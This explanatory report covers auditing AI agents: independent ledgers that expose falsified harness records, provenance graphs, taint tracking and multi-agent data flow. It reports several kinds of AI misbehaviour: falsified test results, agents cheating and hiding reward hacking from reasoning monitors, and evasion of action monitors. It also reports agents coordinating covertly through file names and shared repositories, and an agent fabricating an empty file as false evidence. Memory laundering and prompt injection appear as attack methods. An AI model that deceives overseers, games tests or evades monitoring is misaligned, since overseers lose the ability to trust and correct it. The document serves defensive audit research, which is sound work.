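Dai and colleagues propose a second record of the run that the harness does not write. Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they placed a recorder at each point. A proxy (a program that relays traffic) between the harness and the model logs each request and reply. Another recorder, in the environment, logs process starts and file changes. In later tests it also logged exit codes, the numbers programs return to signal success or failure.

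Both recorders write to one append-only ledger outside the harness. The ledger has a hash chain, and a public service time-stamps its latest entry. A separate program copies the harness's own record as it grows, which exposes any later edit.

A script then splits the record into units. A unit is one piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. The script compares the record with the ledger in both directions:

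- If the ledger contains a unit that the record lacks, the harness omitted it.
- If the record contains a unit that the ledger lacks, the harness invented or rewrote it.

In the runs with aider's invented test result, the ledger ends with the model's real reply. Nothing in the ledger matches the closing statement, so the script reports the statement as false. In the other 14 runs, the ledger contains a reply that the record lacks. The comparison detected all 28 false records.

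The script looks for a literal match within a single ledger entry, so nobody has to judge what is plausible, and a forger cannot assemble a sentence from fragments of several entries. However, each harness's format needs its own short rule for splitting the record, and most formats need exemptions for text that never passes through the proxy. The most common example is the last tool output of a run, which the harness saves but does not need to send back to the model.

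The main part of the system is about 230 lines of code. In the tests with GPT-5.5, the ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. The tests actually used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept every version.

### Results on altered and unaltered records

| Test | False or altered records caught | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
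|---|---|---|
| Aider writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Sonnet 5 runs, on which the researchers wrote the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 runs, held out while the researchers wrote most of the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
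| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The low false-alarm figure for the DeepSeek runs is unreliable because the researchers added some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these flags concerned the final tool output, and 27 of the 37 records came from SWE-agent. It is safer to compare the 109 detections with these 37 false alarms, since an auditor working with a new format will not yet have a complete list of exemptions.

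The GPT-5.5 test avoids this problem because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison caught all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of them, where SWE-agent's calls were missing.

The script raised no false alarms in 84 records, which would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5% if the records were independent. They were not fully independent, because they covered the same 14 tasks. The rules were at least strict enough to detect a mismatch, since the script flagged all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared them with the ledger of a run on a different task.

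The missed alterations show where a forger would most likely succeed. In one GPT-5.5 run, the alteration changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final tool output. The harness had never sent that output to the model, so the proxy had no copy of it. This gap matters because coding agents often run tests last. The environment recorder can partly cover it by logging the test's exit code, but it does not log the output. The comparison also ignores prompts written by the harness, since no other party witnesses them.

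The researchers then gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records. The script caught all 65 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the words appeared in the ledger, not how many times. A forger could therefore copy an old "all tests pass" to a point after the tests had begun to fail. A stricter rule, under which each ledger entry can normally support only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. But it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from the cline harness, while the original rule had flagged none of them.

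### A harness that lies to the model as well

The proxy records what the harness sends to the model, so if the harness sends the same false result to the model and its own log, the proxy records that result too. Dai and colleagues created this case with another harness, mini-SWE-agent. They added code that, when a particular test failed, replaced the output with a passing result before it reached the model or the log. This happened in 11 of 14 runs, and the proxy recorded the false result each time. The environment recorder had the real exit code, and a check of the exit codes caught all 11 false results without flagging any of 14 runs with unaltered output.

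In two of the runs, the fault was still present at the end. Sonnet reported this correctly when it had only the harness's record. When it also had the ledger, it reported both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few to measure the effect, but they suggest that a reader can mistake a repeated falsehood for independent confirmation.

The agents in the July 2026 incident created a similar problem by getting false tool output into their transcripts. A proxy would have recorded the same false output on its way to the model. A process log could have shown that the command in the transcript never ran, provided the agents could not also alter that log.

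The ledger's reliability depends on its separation from the harness. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and gave the two recorders separate database accounts. No connection bypassed the proxy in the 84 runs on the first three harnesses. The earlier runs were less secure because the harness inherited login details that would have let it add entries to the ledger, although none of the five did so.

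The organisation that runs the recorders can still rewrite the ledger. One check is to compare the ledger with the model provider's copies of the calls, which matched it in those 84 runs. For the two harnesses that the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls, though all of these matched. The check is also weaker if the provider and the operator are the same company, as they were when OpenAI tested its own models in July.

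The experiments covered five coding harnesses, one operator and runs of at most seven minutes. They do not show how many exemptions the method would need for agents that work for days, use a web browser or pass work to one another.

### Other sources of a second account

Disputes over who caused a fault on someone else's computer long predate AI agents. *A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) describes a customer who runs programs on machines that a cloud provider controls. If data leaks or a result is wrong, the customer and provider may be unable to tell which of them caused it. A company that rents an agent has the same problem, often with separate suppliers for the harness and the model. *Practical accountability for distributed systems* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) adds that the parties may be competitors who do not want to share information.

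*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) has each machine in a network keep a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. If one machine deletes a message from its log, the machine at the other end still has a record of it. The system guarantees that any fault affecting a correctly working machine will eventually be detected, with proof of which machine was responsible, and that a correctly working machine can defend itself against a false accusation.

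In *PeerReview*, other machines act as witnesses and periodically inspect each machine's hash-chained log. A fixed formula assigns the witnesses, so a misbehaving machine cannot choose ones that would collude with it. The witnesses compare the machine's behaviour with that of a trusted copy of its software. This works only if the software always responds in the same way to the same messages. Language models generally do not, so a witness replaying an agent's run would have to take the model's replies from the log and could check only what the harness did with them.

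Witnesses also have to be willing to check the logs. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) points out that *PeerReview* does not withstand selfish machines, which avoid their share of the work. Companies that had to pay to audit one another's agents would have a similar reason to audit less thoroughly.

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) applies replay to ordinary software. In its example, the game Counterstrike, each player's own computer keeps count of the ammunition, so one player, Alice, cannot see whether another, Bob, has changed his count. If Bob runs the game in an accountable virtual machine, a simulated computer that records what enters and leaves it, Alice can later replay the recording on a clean copy of the game and look for differences. Haeberlen and colleagues designed the method to work without changes to the program under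 audit, which would suit harnesses that developers do not want to rewrite.

The operating system can also provide a second account, because programs need it to open files, start other programs and use the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the system's kernel, or core. It observes network and kernel events without changes to the agent's code, then matches the agent's exchanges with the model to their effects on the machine. Dai and colleagues' ledger is similar, but they also compare the outside account with the harness's record in both directions, and they measured how often that comparison fails.

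Hardware attestation shows only which program ran. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. When the program loads, the processor computes a digest of it and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor can compare this digest with that of the published code. A lab could use this to prove that it had not modified its harness or its recorder.

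Attestation would have detected the modified version of aider but not SWE-agent's missing calls, because the published program drops those calls. The signature is also trustworthy only if the hardware's keys stay secret, and the Foreshadow attack of 2018 showed that researchers could extract such keys from Intel processors.

Every one of these methods still leaves an auditor dependent on someone:

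| Source of the second account | Whom or what the auditor has to trust | What can still be false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside ledger | The operator, and the barrier between harness and ledger | Prompts, and the text of the last tool output |
| *PeerReview* | At least one honest, active witness per machine, and the reference software | Events that never affect another machine |
| Accountable virtual machine | The reference copy of the software, and the computer that replays the run | Inputs that nobody else saw |
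| Operating-system observation | The kernel, and everyone with administrator rights | Events on other machines |
| Provider's stored copy | The model provider | What the tools really did, and calls the provider no longer holds |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer, and the published code | Anything the published code records wrongly |

An outside ledger combined with the provider's copies is the most practical choice for a lab that wants to test agents now, because it needs no special hardware or changes to the model. An auditor who distrusts the lab should ask someone outside it to run the environment recorder, because the provider has no record of which processes ran.

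### Written reasoning that misleads without edits

None of these methods can show that a model's written reasoning describes how it reached its answer. A proxy can confirm that the model produced certain words, but a complete, unaltered record of those words can still leave out the real reason for an action.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked for cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone who read the other transcripts would have concluded that the model had worked out the answer itself.

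Training can make the omissions more common. Developers watch for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on both a model's written reasoning and its answers. The run was not part of any production model's training, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

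During the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. The model was cheating more, but a reviewer who searched the reasoning for admissions would have seen a slight improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

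In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although a single pair of runs cannot show how large the effect would be in other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

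In the July transcripts, agents planned their cheating openly, which shows how much investigators can learn from models that have not come under such pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor written reasoning alongside other safety methods, because monitoring misses some misbehaviour and the reasoning may become less informative. There are signs that this is happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

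Google could identify the unmentioned shortcuts because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Investigators can do the same by comparing an agent's explanation with the files it changed and the commands it ran. But checking actions alone is not always enough. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models had.

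## How data provenance is recorded and where it is lost

Even accurate and complete transcripts may not show where a result came from. In the 200-task test, a manager could have every transcript and verdict and still not know which ones were used to calculate the published 60%. Finding out requires a provenance record, which links each result to the data and steps that produced it.

### Provenance as a graph

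Researchers usually represent provenance as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). A widely adopted model is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published in 2013. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, describe its three kinds of node:

- An entity is a piece of data, such as a file or a verdict.
- An activity is a process that uses or produces data, such as scoring.
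- An agent is the person or software responsible for an activity, so PROV's agents include people as well as AI models.

The arrows point backwards, from a result to whatever produced it. In the 200-task test, the graph begins with the task file. For task 3, it continues as follows:

1. An attempt used task 3 from the task file and generated a transcript and a set of finished files. The first agent is responsible for the attempt.
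2. A scoring step used the transcript, the finished files and the criteria, and generated a verdict. The scorer is responsible.
3. A summarising step used this verdict and the other 199, and generated the summary. The third agent is responsible.
4. The lab derived the published figure, 60%, from the summary.

With all 200 tasks, the graph has just over 1,000 nodes. An auditor can start at the 60% figure and trace it back to every verdict and to the version of the task file. If the criteria for task 17 turn out to be faulty, the auditor can also trace forward to the results they affected. If someone left 50 failures out of the summary, those 50 verdicts would have no link to it in the graph, unless that person could edit the graph too.

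### Influence and support

PROV can record that the scorer read a transcript, but it has no relation for whether the transcript justified the verdict. Wang and colleagues add relations for support and contradiction in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of research on agent provenance. They distinguish influence from support. An input influenced an output if the output would have been different without it. It supports a claim if its content, assuming it is true, gives a reader good reason to accept the claim.

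Suppose the first agent writes in its transcript for task 3 that graders should be lenient, and the scorer passes the task because of this. The request influenced the verdict, but it is not evidence that the work meets the criteria. For task 5, the finished files include a test report showing that the work meets every criterion, but the scorer passes the task without opening it, so evidence that supports the verdict had no influence on it.

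The table shows how an auditor could establish four of the survey's nine relations.

| Relation | How to establish it | Example for task 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Read the harness's log | The harness gave the scorer a transcript and ten files |
| Derivation | Compare the two contents | The summary rewords the verdict |
| Dependence | Remove the input and run the step again | Without the request for leniency, the scorer fails the task |
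| Support | Judge one content against the other, by a standard fixed in advance | The finished files miss a criterion, so they do not support a pass |

A statement can come from a source that does not support it, as when a summary misreports a verdict. Citations are weak evidence of provenance because a model can cite a passage it did not use.

A harness can log use directly, but more detailed logging will not show dependence or support. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to log individual steps and spend the rest of their budget on the ability to replay runs and on a fixed procedure for judging support. However, testing whether the summary depends on each of the 200 verdicts would take at least 200 re-runs, and random variation in the model's output could be mistaken for dependence. A replay can also miss a real source, because if two files contain the same fact, removing either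 one may leave the output unchanged.

### Recording links during a run

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, follows a request as it passes through several services. The first service gives the request a trace identifier, which each service includes in its calls to the next. Each service records its part of the work as a span, with start and end times and the identifier of the span that called it. One trace could link the orchestrator's assignment of task 3, the first agent's tool calls and the scorer's verdict.

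A distributed trace shows which step called which, and when, but not whether content from one step ended up in another. If a service fails to pass on the trace identifier, the trace splits in two. Data can also move between runs that never call each other, such as when one agent writes a file and another reads it a week later.

Souza and colleagues built a system that records the data as well as the calls. It extends PROV to represent AI agents, tool executions and model calls. Once a programmer adds a one-line marker to a tool's code, the system captures the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the model captures the prompt, the response and details such as the model's name and settings. The system links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it.

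The system is meant for any workflow with AI agents, and the researchers' example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effects of possible control decisions, and another program scores the predictions. An agent that uses GPT-4o then chooses a decision. If the choice is surprising, a user can trace it back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, or forward to the layers it affected. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development, so the researchers demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's. They did not measure how complete or accurate the graphs were.

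The decision for each layer of a 3D print also uses the decision for the previous layer, and a print can have thousands of layers. The full history of the decision for layer 1,000 therefore includes all 999 earlier decisions and doesn't show which ones mattered.

Taint tracking labels data from certain kinds of sources and copies the label to anything made from that data. For agents, its main purpose is to keep the model from following instructions in emails, web pages and other untrusted text, as Gemini did with Tenable's planted log entry. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Before the agent uses a tool, Fides checks the labels against a fixed policy. The policy can, for example, block an email if untrusted text could have influenced the decision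 to send it.

When a text combines two files, its label is derived from theirs. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the other, only Ben and Chloe, who may read both, may read the combined text. A label can also list everyone who could have written to a file. The combined text then gets all the names from both lists, which makes its label a rough provenance record.

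### Why language models break the chain

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next. If the program adds two numbers, the tracker can identify which two went into the total. A language model offers no such path:

1. The harness joins the instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool outputs into one long text.
2. The model processes the whole text, and any part of it can affect any part of the reply.
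3. The reply has no built-in mark showing which inputs the model used. The model can name its sources, but that statement is also generated text and may be wrong.
4. The harness adds the reply to the conversation, where it becomes an input to the next call. By then the original source may survive only as a paraphrase.

The cautious solution is to give each reply the labels of all its inputs. Costa and colleagues use this rule and call it sound but possibly too conservative. If each tool output had a 2% chance of being untrusted, a conversation with 50 outputs would have a 64% chance of including at least one untrusted output, and a conversation with 200 would have a 98% chance. Everything the model wrote after the first untrusted output would also count as untrusted. In the 200-task test, one web page quoted in one transcript could pass its label to the verdict, the summary and the published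 60%.

Fides limits this spread by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's conversation. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use a tool to send the variable's contents to a colleague. If the model needs information about the text, a second model without tools can read it and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL, another system for securing agents, also keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. Variables also help auditors, because the harness can identify exactly which stored text it passed to which tool.

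With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard test of planted instructions. Using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under enforced policies. But the guarantee covers only data that flows directly into a tool call, so someone who could see which tools the agent called, and in what order, might still learn something about secret data.

The other option is to label a reply only with the inputs that seem to have affected it. Costa and colleagues discuss a method that identifies the influential messages and then generates a new reply from those messages alone. This can limit how far labels spread, but any method that estimates influence can miss a source.

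*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of sources that simple trackers miss. In one, an agent paraphrases a confidential medical note, so a search for the original wording finds nothing. In another, a poisoned search result makes the agent call a different tool, although none of the result's text needs to appear in the call. In the third, an agent saves a financial forecast to memory and uses it in a report three days later. A tracker that covers only the current session has no record of where the forecast came from.

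NeuroTaint searches an agent's log after a run for flows from suspect sources to tool calls. It compares meaning as well as wording, and it saves labels along with the agent's memories. If it finds no matching content, it tests whether the agent would have made the same tool call without the suspect source. On 400 scenarios covering 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides.

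NeuroTaint's developers built this test around the kinds of flow their tool was designed to find, while Fides was designed to block unsafe actions as they happen. The gap between the scores is therefore weak evidence of which system would make an agent safer. NeuroTaint also relies on the log it analyses, so a missing or false entry could cause it to identify the wrong source.

### Sources lost in retrieval, summaries and memory

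Long-running agents cannot fit everything into one prompt, so they save notes, merge them into shorter ones and retrieve the relevant ones later. Source labels can be lost at each step.

Retrieval can preserve sources if every stored passage keeps an identifier. The identifier shows that the harness supplied the passage, but not that the passage influenced or supports the answer. Links between steps can also help an agent find the right evidence. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) tested these links on artificial records of agents' runs and found that they improved retrieval slightly but consistently, mainly when the evidence was spread over several events.

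Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that provenance is usually the first thing lost when notes are merged, because many sourced records become one unsourced summary. The summary can then seem better supported than it is. If three notes all came from the same web page, a reader who learns only that three notes agree may mistake them for independent evidence.

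Ordinary software faults can also corrupt provenance records. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that copied only a fixed list of fields when it merged notes. It silently dropped the rest, including a count of how many earlier records supported each note. A separate fault made the count too high when the model listed the same record twice in one merge. The developers now compare the total count before and after merging.

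When an agent's memory doesn't keep track of sources, the agent can attribute facts to the wrong source or treat an inference as something it observed. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to storing memories as plain text, without separating evidence from inference or linking mentions of the same thing. In the paper's example, a user asks how many screenplays Joanna has written. Her screenplays come up in several conversations, so an agent may count the same one twice.

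MEMIR stores the original passages separately from the claims a model draws from them, and every claim must point to at least one passage. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about 20 long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 points, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. But on another test, a model acting as judge preferred several competitors on questions that required combining facts. Both tests score answers, so they show that keeping sources can help an agent answer correctly, but they don't measure how often agents name the wrong source.

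Memory systems can also make a doubtful statement sound certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks suggesting that a user, Alice, had become an administrator. Both products stored this as a plain fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Alice was allowed only to view files, and agents that relied on the stored claim approved requests she had no right to make.

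The problem also arose without an attacker. In some of Kwon's test conversations, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role later, in a session the memory system didn't process. Both products kept the old fact without any sign that it might be out of date. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both updated the memory and the agent made no wrong approvals.

The confidence of a memory's wording affected the agents' approvals more than its source did. When the memory described Alice as an administrator without qualification, all five models approved every request that an administrator could make. Attributing the statement to a user clearly changed the results for only one model. When the memory described Alice as "probably" an administrator, two models made no wrong approvals and the other three made far fewer.

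Kwon then gave three of the models an official directory to check. They made no wrong approvals and still approved the valid requests. These were small, artificial tests by one researcher, and the directory was always right. The results suggest that restoring a source label may not be enough to correct an agent's decisions, and that important decisions need a second source.

In the 200-task test, the scorer's memory might contain the note "criteria for task 3 are relaxed". The lab's engineers might have decided this, or the scorer might have picked it up from the first agent's transcript. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls the loss of this distinction "authority collapse". It can happen even if the note is true and contains no hidden instruction.

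An attacker could exploit the loss of provenance that occurs when an agent shortens what it reads. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads untrusted content during one task and saves a shortened version to memory. That version omits the source and the malicious wording but may keep the part that triggers an action in a later task. The paper proposes that the platform, instead of the model, record each memory's source, trust level and history of changes. A separate check would use this information before the agent takes a risky action.

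*Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that a memory system can keep every stored state traceable to its original observation if the observation stays in the archive and every update keeps valid references. Meeting these conditions can conflict with privacy. Ding and colleagues point out that a permanent record makes it hard to honour deletion requests, and they found no work that resolves this conflict. Crosby and Wallach's history tree lets an operator delete agreed entries and prove that no others were deleted, but the same information would remain in any summaries an agent had already made.

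### Three gaps in the research

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. They started from 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions. They found gaps in how systems use provenance, how researchers test it and how developers protect it.

Few of the systems use detailed provenance for more than one or two purposes. Citation checkers can link a claim to a document, but they mostly do not track an agent's tool calls and memory. Security systems such as Fides track data into tool calls, but often do not check whether evidence supports a claim.

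None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence, through tools and memory, to the final answer and recovery from errors. Such a test would be hard to build. It is difficult to measure how complete a record is because the missing part was never recorded. Two careful people may also draw different but defensible graphs of the same run, so there may be no one correct graph to score against.

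Protection against later changes is the least developed area. None of the systems in the survey's main comparison reports tamper-evident, signed or attested records, so whoever holds such a record could remove the link between a failed verdict and the summary without detection. The comparison relies on published descriptions, which may omit existing protections, and the researchers chose and classified the works without an independent second reviewer. There are exceptions outside that comparison, such as Ding and colleagues' MemLineage, which combines a graph of how each memory was derived with a Merkle-tree log.

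## Why more agents make data flow harder to audit

In the 200-task test, three agents and an orchestrator pass data along a few known paths. A larger group has more possible paths, more separate logs, more handoffs and often more than one owner. These differences can make a result harder to trace, but how much harder depends on the group's structure as well as its size.

### Groups in use today

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely designed agents to coordinate with one another. The report drew on talks with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. In customer service, a router might pass a query to a specialist agent along with the full original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were an exception,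 because they start several worker agents under an orchestrator.

*Five months treating bugs like patients and coding agents like a medical team* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes how the database company Cockroach Labs divides work in stages among coding agents with separate roles named after hospital staff, from triage nurses to discharge nurses. The agents' work has to pass reviews before it goes into the product. In five months, the agents processed more than a million lines of code, and the company reversed only seven changes.

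AI developers run much larger groups. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 Anthropic agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999. In the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board.

### Possible routes

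If every agent can send data to every other, n agents have n(n − 1) possible one-way channels. A tree, in which each agent except the top one takes work from a single other agent, has only n − 1 links.

| Group | Members | Links in a tree | Possible one-way channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200-task test, with its orchestrator | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Ten agents | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| A hundred agents | 100 | 99 | 9,900 |
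| Anthropic's proof team | 1,000 | 999 | 999,000 |

The number of routes through intermediaries grows even faster. Among ten fully connected agents, a fact can travel from one agent to another by 109,601 routes that visit no agent twice, compared with one route if the agents are connected in a tree.

Most organisations are structured more like trees, so the number of possible channels overstates the problem for them. Doubling the number of agents in a tree only about doubles the number of links to log. Most of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted are structured this way.

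The proof team is a less clear case. Although its chain of command was a tree, all 1,000 agents also shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work, so any agent's note could reach any other agent. Anthropic had only 1,000 connections to watch, one between each agent and the database, which is manageable. But if a database logs what each agent wrote and not what it read, an auditor has to consider 999,000 possible pairs of writer and reader.

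### The order of events

Each agent's log records the order of that agent's own events, but the order of events in different logs can be unknown. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport set out when one event in a network of computers definitely happened before another. This is the case if the first event comes earlier in the same log, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects the two. For any other pair of events, the logs are compatible with either order. Computer scientists call this incomplete ordering a partial order.

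The gap matters when agents share data that changes. Suppose the first agent in the 200-task test edits the file of grading criteria that the scorer reads. The verdict rests on the altered criteria only if the edit came before the scorer read the file. Two separate logs without reliable clocks may not show which came first.

Two logs of 10 events each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways. A third log of 10 events raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

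Messages between the agents rule out many of these orders. If the first agent hands over a task after its fifth event and waits for the second agent to finish, only one order is possible. More orders remain possible when the agents work in parallel. If each learns at the halfway point that the other has finished its first five events, 63,504 orders remain. If they check in with each other after every event, 1,024 remain.

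Clocks help even more, because timestamps settle the order of most events. A call to a language model usually takes at least a second, and computers on one network can usually keep their clocks within a few milliseconds of each other. Timestamps are less useful when two events fall very close together, or when an agent controls the machine that supplies the time. For the criteria file, the lab doesn't need to work out the order of events if it numbers each version and has the harness record which one the scorer read.

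### Source links lost at handoffs

Suppose each handoff between agents has a 95% chance of preserving the link between data and its source, and that losses are independent. The chance of preserving every link is then about 60% for a chain of ten handoffs (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% for a chain of twenty.

The chance that a chain stays complete depends on its length, not on the number of agents. With one lead and 999 helpers, an assignment reaches any helper in one handoff, so its link survives 95% of the time. If each agent instead delegates to two others, a group of about the same size is nine handoffs deep, and a chain from top to bottom stays complete 63% of the time.

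The assumption of independence is also doubtful. One badly designed message format might cause all the losses, and they would then fall on the same chains. An engineer who found the faulty format could repair most of the broken chains at once. If each of ten handoffs fails 5% of the time, the share of complete chains can be anywhere from 50%, if no two failures fall on the same chain, to 95%, if they always do.

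Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends a plain-text request to a booking agent without naming the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. An auditor who tried to trace "business class" back to the contractor's request would not find it there, because the booking agent had added it.

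Reid and colleagues propose a form with a field for each detail. When the booking agent finds the airport and cabin fields empty, it stops and asks. The company could also add a required field for the source of each value and have its software reject any handoff that leaves the field blank. Handoffs would then almost never lose the link between a value and its source, though an agent could still fill in the wrong source. Reid and colleagues also recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received, which would have exposed the booking agent's assumption.

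### Unplanned channels

Agents can pass data through any place where one can write and another can read, even if nobody intended it for messages. A log of the messages agents send one another won't include data passed this way.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file whose name described it as the exported mailing list, instead of reporting that there was no list. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Over four days, each of the four agents spent more than eight hours on the search, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

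The file was empty, so a search for copied or paraphrased text would have found nothing. The false claim came from the file's name and the fact that it existed. A record of who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real export.

Agents have also used such channels on purpose. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote messages to one another in file names. During the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The runs were meant to be independent, but because all 122 could reach the same public website, there were 14,762 possible one-way channels between them. An auditor who treated each transcript as self-contained would have missed the source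 of anything that came from another run.

A channel between agents doesn't have to involve text. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs could not communicate directly and could only observe and respond to each other's prices. These programs were much simpler than language models, but agents that set prices could affect one another in the same way, and a log of their messages would be empty.

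Isolating agents makes data flow easier to audit because it leaves only a few shared places to examine. In the proof experiment, each agent worked in its own isolated environment without internet access, connected to the outside only through a gateway that carried its calls to the model and its requests to the database and the code repository. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed every action later.

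The list is only as reliable as the barriers around it, as the agents' misuse of OpenAI's package store showed. Developers should therefore log every shared place that agents can write to, including services not intended for communication.

### Divided custody

When agents belong to different companies, each company usually holds only its own part of the trail. Nian and colleagues point out that people and programs also copy agents' output into emails, reports and ticketing systems, which strip out the details of how an agent produced it. Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain, because nobody can join one organisation's records to another's.

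Suppose the lab hires one company to score its 200 tasks and another to host the model. The lab holds the transcripts, the scoring company holds the reasons for each verdict, and the host holds copies of the calls to the model. The scoring company may want to keep its criteria secret so that future models cannot be trained on them. The transcripts may contain personal data the lab is not allowed to share. Even if all three sets of records are complete and accurate, an auditor might be unable to see them together.

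Audits are also harder when agents' logs are kept for different lengths of time. If the host deletes its copies after 30 days and the others keep theirs for a year, the full trail exists for only 30 days. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of how organisations control what agents may do, lists this as one way auditing several agents differs from auditing a single program. Every log along the chain has to remain available, consistent and searchable until the investigation is over.

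Private agreements to share logs multiply quickly as more companies take part. Ten companies negotiating in pairs would need 45 agreements, but under a common framework each would sign only once. Reid and colleagues propose such a framework, with a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log. Each company would sign the log's record of its own agents' actions, committing itself to that account.

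The technical part of this is feasible, since companies can publish hashes of their records immediately and disclose the contents only in a dispute. The harder questions are about what they are willing to disclose. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, nobody has settled how much of a chain each party should see or whose evidence should determine liability. A complete log may also contain personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it valuable to thieves.

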